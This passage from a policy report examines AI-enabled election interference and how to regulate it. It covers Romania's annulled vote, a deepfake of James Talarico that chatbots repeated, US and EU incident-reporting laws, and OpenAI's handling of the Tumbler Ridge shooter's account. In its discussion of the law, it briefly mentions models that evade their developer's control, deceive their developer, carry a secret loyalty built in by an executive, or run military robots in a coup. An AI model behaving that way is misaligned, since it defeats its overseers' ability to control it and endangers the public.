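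On 6 December, four days after confirming the first-round result, the court unanimously annulled the election. Romanians abroad were already voting in the second round. The judges relied on the declassified notes and found that undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology and AI had distorted the campaign. The court did not need to establish that Russia was responsible, because these would be breaches whoever committed them. It also did not identify any AI model.

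In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said a court should not annul an election based on classified intelligence alone, because the parties cannot test it properly. It recommended annulment only where serious breaches may have affected the result. The commission set out general principles and did not rule on Romania's decision.

Georgescu could not stand in the repeat election in May 2025, which Nicușor Dan won. That September, prosecutors charged him over an alleged plot with a mercenary leader after the annulment, which he denies. They also alleged Russian involvement in the online campaign. Their account goes further than the 2024 notes, but the court did not have it when it annulled the vote.

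### How much evidence a state should need

The standard should rise with the damage a mistake would do. The thresholds below are a suggestion based on the French and Romanian cases.

| Action | Evidence it should require | What a mistake could cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking a platform to check accounts | Signs that they are fake or coordinated | Some real users lose their accounts for a while |
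| Warning candidates or the public | Clear coordination and misleading content | The state discredits a true story or helps a false one spread |
| Blaming a foreign government | Technical traces, plus confirmation from a separate source | A diplomatic dispute, while the real sponsor escapes |
| Annulling an election | Serious breaches that could have changed the result, proved with evidence the candidates can challenge | Millions of people lose a valid vote |

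Viginum's work is usually enough to support reporting an operation to a platform or warning the public. Brillant said the agency gathers clues, while other services, particularly intelligence agencies, have to find the proof. Viginum measures how visible an operation was and leaves the courts to decide whether it affected the vote.

At the French hearing, Sylvie Josserand, a member of the far-right National Rally, cited a Viginum report finding that false information takes up only 0.16% of the time French people spend on media. This is an average, so a false story could still have reached many voters just before polling day. But the low figure is a good reason not to assume that an operation changed a result just because the operation existed.

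Romania's court probably had enough evidence to justify an urgent investigation into campaign funding. The case for annulment was weaker, because nobody had shown how many votes the TikTok campaign had changed. But the judges had very little time, and letting the second round continue could have put someone in office through an unlawful campaign. A legal way to postpone the vote for a few weeks would have helped.

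### The fake video of James Talarico

The 2026 American midterm elections tested how well people outside government could detect interference. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a video in which a supposed former student accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee, of sexual abuse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account.

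*Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, gives the most detailed description of how the video spread. Someone had created the account in September using a real man's name and photograph. Fifteen bots shared the video at once, and then a right-wing account with 185,000 followers shared it. The man told fact-checkers that he was not the person in the video.

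The analysis company Graphika attributed the video to Storm-1516 within about a day. The network had made almost the same accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, in October 2024. Darren Linvill of Clemson University found that accounts sharing the new material had also shared the network's earlier work, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). Hany Farid of Dartmouth College judged that the video was probably AI-generated, but none of this evidence identifies the model used.

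A day is quick for an investigation, but a viral video can spread widely in that time. The video had more than 1.3 million views by early November, and roughly two-thirds of them came before or around the time of Graphika's finding. Copies were still online a week after the original appeared, as were copies of a cruder fake about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate in Ohio. The Brown video attributed invented claims to a real former intern of his, who could deny them when a journalist called.

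Before the Talarico video, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee had also used AI to depict him, in an advertisement it published openly in March, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). Unlike the Talarico video, that advertisement had American makers whom viewers could identify.

### How chatbots repeated the accusation

Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard, which monitors false claims, asked several AI systems whether Talarico had faced such an accusation. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot chatbots repeated the invented story. The AI Overview above Google's search results did the same, and cited pages that did not mention the accusation.

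In the first hours after a false story appears, a chatbot that searches the web may find many posts repeating it and no article refuting it, a gap that researchers call a data void. A careful answer would be that the accusation came from an unverified video and that no reliable source had confirmed it.

Chatbots had done better a few weeks earlier, when NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods, but the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). One question concerned the shelling of a Kyiv monastery in June, which reporters had already had weeks to cover.

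Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested language models on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. Those subjects were chosen to be difficult, so this is not the models' usual error rate. But a brand-new accusation against a candidate is also difficult, because it has had little or no mainstream coverage.

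### X and the federal agencies

Six days before the Talarico video, X announced that it had suspended 13,000 accounts linked to influence operations from Iran, China and Russia. *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026) notes that X did not say how many belonged to each country. The number is hard to interpret without a breakdown, since 13,000 dormant accounts may matter less than one that reaches a million people. If Shalev's dates are right, the account that posted the Talarico video already existed and was not suspended. It may have done nothing suspicious by then.

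The US federal government had responded publicly more quickly two years earlier. In October 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA blamed Russia for a fake video of destroyed ballots a day after it appeared.

The Trump administration has since dismantled much of that system. In February 2025 it disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and CISA halted its work on election disinformation. The State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation in April, and in August the intelligence director announced deep cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated the agencies' work. Officials argued that such units had encouraged censorship of Americans. Excluding domestic speech, as Viginum does, is one way to address that objection, though an agency still has to decide which accounts are foreign.

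CISA did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the Talarico and Brown videos. As of the night before the election, Shalev (2026), in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico*, had found no public statement from the intelligence director, the FBI or CISA blaming Russia. The government may still have known of Russia's involvement. Two senior Democrats, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, said after a classified briefing in late October that Russia was "going after Democrats". They could not publish the evidence behind the briefing, so voters had to rely on a private company, two university researchers and the man whose face was in the video.

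## Rules on identifying customers and reporting misuse

If an American AI company had discovered that its model made the fake video of James Talarico, California's law on AI incidents would not have required the company to tell anyone. Broader reporting rules could change that, and know-your-customer rules could help establish who a report is about. Legislators and officials wrote most of the existing rules with hackers, weapons or violence in mind.

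### The American proposal for cloud companies

On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains that the rule would cover "infrastructure as a service". This means renting out processors, storage and networks on which customers run software of their own choosing. The process would have four steps:

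1. The cloud company writes an identification programme and checks who each foreign customer is. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*, it also has to confirm the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the customer.
2. Foreign resellers do the same. The American company is responsible for their compliance and certifies the programmes to the department every year, as the law firm Baker Botts describes.
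3. If a foreign customer trains a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking, the company reports it to the department.
4. The department can ban or restrict customers from particular countries, and it can exempt some companies from the rule.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the proposal, named fraud, theft and terrorism among the risks it had in mind.

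AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025. The rule rested on two executive orders, one from 2021 on hacking and one from the Biden administration on AI, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, which weakened the legal basis for requiring reports on AI training.

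Even if the rule were in force, it would miss most political misuse. Someone who pays for ChatGPT or Claude is using a finished product rather than renting a server, so the checks would not apply to the vendor in Istanbul, the lone Bangladeshi actor or the bodyguard in Seoul. They would not apply to American customers either, including a consultancy working for a candidate for governor. The training reports would be no more useful, because political actors rarely train large models. CopyCop, the Russian network of fake news sites, probably used a small open-weight model.

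The rule might help with rented servers and resellers. If CopyCop ran its models on an American cloud, the cloud provider would have to find out who was behind the account. Checks on beneficial owners could also expose a shell company like the one through which MiniMax sold access to Claude. But an identity check only establishes who the customer is. The French advertising agency behind 70 fake news sites was a real company and could have passed with its own documents.

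### How banks report suspicious customers

The law firm Wilson Sonsini compared the cloud proposal to the identity checks that American banks carry out. Banks must also report suspicious activity, but the proposal would require this only for AI training.

Under American rules in 2025, a bank had to report a transaction of $5,000 or more, normally within 30 days, if it had reason to suspect that the money came from crime or that the transaction had no apparent lawful purpose. The report went to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury bureau with a database that investigators can search. The bank was not allowed to tell the customer about the report, and the law protected the bank from lawsuits over it.

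Banks file many reports because they risk a large fine if they miss a money launderer and lose very little by filing an unnecessary one. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports in 2023. AI companies would have the same incentive under similar rules. A hypothetical provider with 500 million users that reported one in every 10,000 of them each year would file 50,000 reports. Spending an hour on each would occupy about 28 full-time staff, and an hour is too short to establish whether a consultancy's client is a front.

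The trigger for reporting would be harder to define for AI than for banks. Banks can be required to report payments above a set amount, but there is no natural threshold for questions about emergency powers, and nearly everyone who asks them is innocent, as the example from South Korea showed. A workable trigger would have to depend on conduct, such as using AI to write as invented voters or to forge a ministry's letters.

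Secrecy is also riskier in politics. There is good reason not to tell a launderer about a report, because they could move the money. But if a provider secretly reported an opposition party's campaign firm to the Treasury, the party could not correct a mistake, and the president's appointees would know about the suspicion before the voters or the party did.

### What the AI incident laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law written specifically for frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists the law's main concerns as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

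The definitions are narrow. A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
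- evaded the control of its developer or user

A developer has to report harm from such an event. It also has to report loss of control of a model, tampering with a model or theft of one, if any of these kills or injures someone. It has to report a model that deceives the developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent.

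New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's definitions but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Because these laws are similar to California's, they would probably miss most political misuse too.

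The European Union's AI Act is broader. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how to comply. Serious incidents include deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. For a breach of rights, the first report is due within 15 days of the provider finding that its model probably contributed.

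The code also lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks that companies must assess, and mentions damage to democratic processes. This requires companies to study what a model could do, before and after release, but not to report each time someone uses it to run a fake newsroom.

The table applies the Californian and European definitions to events like those in the published cases and coup scenarios. No court or regulator has ruled on any of them.

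| Event | California's SB 53 | EU rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A vendor runs a thousand fake accounts before an election | No report | Possibly, if the campaign breaches EU law on fundamental rights |
| Police use a model to choose critics for "control" | No report | Possibly inside the EU, though the Act exempts systems used only for national security |
| An aide drafts an unlawful emergency decree | No report | Unlikely, because the draft has not yet harmed anyone |
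| Unsupervised military robots run by a frontier model kill more than 50 people in a coup | Report | Probably, unless the military exemption applies |
| An executive builds a secret loyalty into a model | Only if the model deceives its developer and materially raises catastrophic risk | Not before it causes a serious incident |

The row on secret loyalty shows a gap in SB 53, which treats a model's deception as an act against its developer. If the chief executive ordered the deception, the company might argue that the model had not deceived its developer. An engineer could still tell the authorities, and SB 53 protects some employees who do, but mainly when they report catastrophic dangers or violations of SB 53 itself.

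None of these laws would have required Anthropic to report the Malaysian platform. Malaysians know about it because Anthropic chose to publish.

### The account that OpenAI banned before a shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then killed herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. The case is the best public example of a provider deciding whether to report a user, though it has nothing to do with elections or coups.

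O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered banning it and referring it to the police. They banned it but found no "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold for a referral. The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

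OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may never tell a chatbot the target, the method and the date. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account to the police if it were discovered now. The change came "several months" before the letter, so it may have preceded the shooting. If so, reviewing accounts banned under the old criteria might have caught this one. The Logic reported that Solomon later asked OpenAI to carry out such a review of messages it had flagged over the past year, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told him one was already under way.

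People who now know what this user did may judge the old threshold too harshly. OpenAI has not published how many other banned accounts would meet the new criteria, or how many of their owners never hurt anyone. It is also not known what the police would have done with a referral in June. The premier of British Columbia, David Eby, said it looked as if OpenAI could have prevented the killings. That is possible, but the police might also have closed the file after one conversation, even with a warning eight months earlier.

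Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told the radio station CKOM that Canada could require companies to notify the police of online threats, but that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that other experts also urged caution, because such a law would affect the privacy of people who had done nothing wrong.

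A threshold designed for violence is poorly suited to political misuse. South Korea's investigators think preparations for martial law took about a year, and for most of that time nothing was imminent. On the night itself the danger was imminent, but a question about dissolving parliament does not mention hurting anybody. The Malaysian platform would not have met the threshold, because it produced artificial views and false allegations. Removing the word "imminent" would bring more coup plotters under the rule, but also many novelists, students and frightened citizens.

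### What Canada has done since

The Canadian government first put pressure on OpenAI. Two weeks after the shooting, ministers summoned the company's safety team and threatened to legislate if the company did not improve its protocols quickly, according to Reuters' *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures* (2026). OpenAI promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Altman also offered to let Canadian experts into the company's safety office. *OpenAI’s Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026) argued that the company was offering internal changes in place of government oversight. The criticism is partly fair, because a company can withdraw a promise whenever it likes.

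The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), on 10 June. The bill would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously harm someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available.

The bill would require a company to file a "digital safety plan" with a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, but would not require it to notify the police. The plan would have to set out the company's criteria, "if any", for deciding when to notify the police about a risk of death or serious injury. It would also have to state how many notifications the company made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by stating that it has none. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026)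 also distinguishes publishing a policy from having a duty to act. Penalties could reach 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

This is a modest but sensible first step in response to Tumbler Ridge. Nobody outside the companies knows how often they call the police, and it is hard to choose a good threshold for reporting without those figures. But the internet policy clinic CIPPIC is right that restricting who can use a chatbot does not determine what a company must do when it detects something alarming, and C-34 largely leaves that to the company.

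Others wanted faster action. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). A few days later, the province's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone is accountable for what an AI does (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*). Prime Minister Mark Carney said that parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant C-34 or a new bill (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

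By 5 December a committee had one day of public testimony left on C-34 and planned to consider amendments in the new year. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) describes a debate mostly about children's accounts and the definition of hatred. The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass.

### How a government gets the records

American police normally need a warrant to read stored messages. To get one, an investigator has to persuade a judge that there is probable cause to believe an account contains evidence of a crime. The warrant specifies the account and what the company must hand over. A subpoena, which no judge has to approve in advance, can be enough to obtain a customer's name, login addresses and payment details. The investigator can also require the company to preserve existing records for 90 days while the application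 is pending, which matters when a provider deletes its logs after 30 days.

These rules come from the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The act also lets a company voluntarily give messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. A plan to storm a parliament could qualify, but a network of fake accounts posing as voters would not. It is also unsettled whether the act covers chatbots, since Congress wrote it for companies that carry messages between people.

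OpenAI contacted the police itself after the Tumbler Ridge attack, but British Columbia's privacy commissioner had less success getting information from the company. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026), the commissioner asked for details of OpenAI's policies and its chatbot's interactions with the attacker, opened an investigation in June after the company did not comply, and issued a binding order in September. By the end of October, OpenAI was challenging the order in court, and the dispute had lasted longer than most election campaigns.

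The victims' families and the province made more progress by suing OpenAI in California. The company asked the judge to dismiss the lawsuits and keep the chats sealed. It argued that conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). In December the judge ordered the conversations made public (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

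The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) adds that the judge rejected OpenAI's claim that the 1986 federal communications privacy law applied to the accounts. If other courts took the same view of chatbots in general, users would lose that law's protection, though the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches might still require police to get a warrant. The ruling came in a civil case about a user who had died, so it does not establish how a court would treat a police demand for a living politician's chats.

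A foreign government has a harder task. It can ask the company, as Malaysia's regulator did, but to compel an American company it usually has to go through the US government under a treaty. A few countries have agreements that let their investigators go to the company directly. The treaty process slows honest investigations, but it also protects dissidents whose governments want their chats.

### What an incumbent could do with these powers

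The main objection to all these rules is that the government enforcing them may be the one seizing power. Suppose a president planning a self-coup passes a law that requires AI companies to report "threats to constitutional order" to the interior ministry. Opposition lawyers start asking a chatbot whether the president can lawfully postpone an election. The companies report the lawyers, which gives the ministry a list of the people most likely to challenge the plan in court.

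The records could be even more useful than the reports. A campaign's prompts may contain its polling, donor list and draft attacks for the final week. A president who got them under the pretext of an investigation would benefit without charging anyone with a crime. Even a rumour of an investigation could stop campaign staff from using the model, or make donors nervous.

Vague definitions make this easier. Canada's bill defines terrorism or violent extremism to include damaging property for a political purpose, if the aim is to force a government to act and the damage could seriously endanger the public. That clearly covers bombing an empty office, but a hostile minister might try to stretch it to protesters who break a valve on a pipeline. The bill uses the definition to determine which content services must limit, so it would not cause anyone to be reported to the police, but a later government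 could use the same definition in a reporting law.

The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that the bill will make people censor themselves and could expose their chats to the police, because a "crisis intervention service" might include officers. This overreads the clause, which requires the chatbot to direct the user to a service but does not tell the company to send the conversation there. The worry about the safety plans is stronger, because a company that has to publish how often it calls the police may start calling more often to avoid looking careless after the next attack.

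### Which safeguards would help

The most familiar reply to the objection is to require court approval. This works best against broad searches, because a judge can refuse a demand for information on everyone who asked about martial law and insist on a named account and a specific offence. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that Canada's constitution sets a similar standard, under which a law authorising a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. But the judge usually hears only from the government, and an investigator who is willing to mislead the court may succeed. Court approval also offers little protection once a president has replaced the judges.

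Reports could go to a body that the government does not control. None of the existing recipients is fully independent. California's emergency office answers to the governor, and the Canadian cabinet would appoint the members of the Digital Safety Commission. France's Viginum, which does not receive AI companies' records, is part of the prime minister's secretariat. For a suspected coup, it would be safer to send the same report to two places, such as a senior prosecutor and a parliamentary committee with opposition members, so that neither could suppress it without the other knowing. However, this would increase the risk of leaks, which could ruin an innocent official or alert the people under suspicion.

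Providers could publish, without naming anyone, how many accounts they reported or banned for political misuse, in which countries, and how many demands for records each government sent. If an interior ministry that normally sends five demands a month sends 200 in the month before an election, journalists would have good reason to ask why. The figures would arrive too late to stop a plot, and in small countries they would need rounding, because "one account at the defence ministry" might identify a person.

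A provider can also preserve records without giving them to anyone. When it bans an account for a serious political operation, it could seal the evidence for a fixed period and open it only for a court. Unlike with automatic reporting, the government would learn nothing by default, and the evidence would survive if the officials under suspicion wiped their own computers, as allegedly happened in Seoul. Canada's bill would make social networks keep certain violent content for a year after removing it, but its chatbot rules contain no such duty. Preservation should be limited to accounts with strong evidence against them, since an archive of everyone's political questions would be a target for hackers and for the next government.

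People whose records a government obtains should eventually find out, because they cannot challenge a search they don't know about. If notice would let a plotter destroy evidence, a judge could allow a delay but set a date on which it ends unless the government justifies an extension. Without that date, an open-ended investigation can keep a search secret indefinitely. Notice would also help people who never had an account, such as the dissidents in a dossier. But the Iranian case showed that a message from an American company can itself put someone in danger.

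Outside audits could check whether a provider watches one party more closely than another. An auditor could send the monitoring system matching requests from invented campaigns on both sides and compare how often it flags them. The auditor could also examine a sample of the accounts the provider chose not to report. Solomon asked experts from the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess OpenAI's new protocols, but the institute is part of the government, so it would be awkward for it to judge whether a provider favours the government. The Illinois audits will be independent, but they need not cover political monitoring unless a developer's own safety framework does.

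Sealed records and published totals look like the best place to start because they give an incumbent the least new information. Mandatory reports that name users need much more caution. They are easiest to justify when someone's life is in danger and hardest to justify when the alleged offence is political.

None of this would restrain a government that controls its courts, parliament and regulators. People there may have to rely on the provider refusing the government's demands, which is easier for a company with no office or staff in the country. Q107's *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions* quotes experts who saw the shooting as an opportunity for Canada to require AI companies to inform the police. Canada has independent judges and a free press to check how such a law is used, but a government without either could copy its wording.
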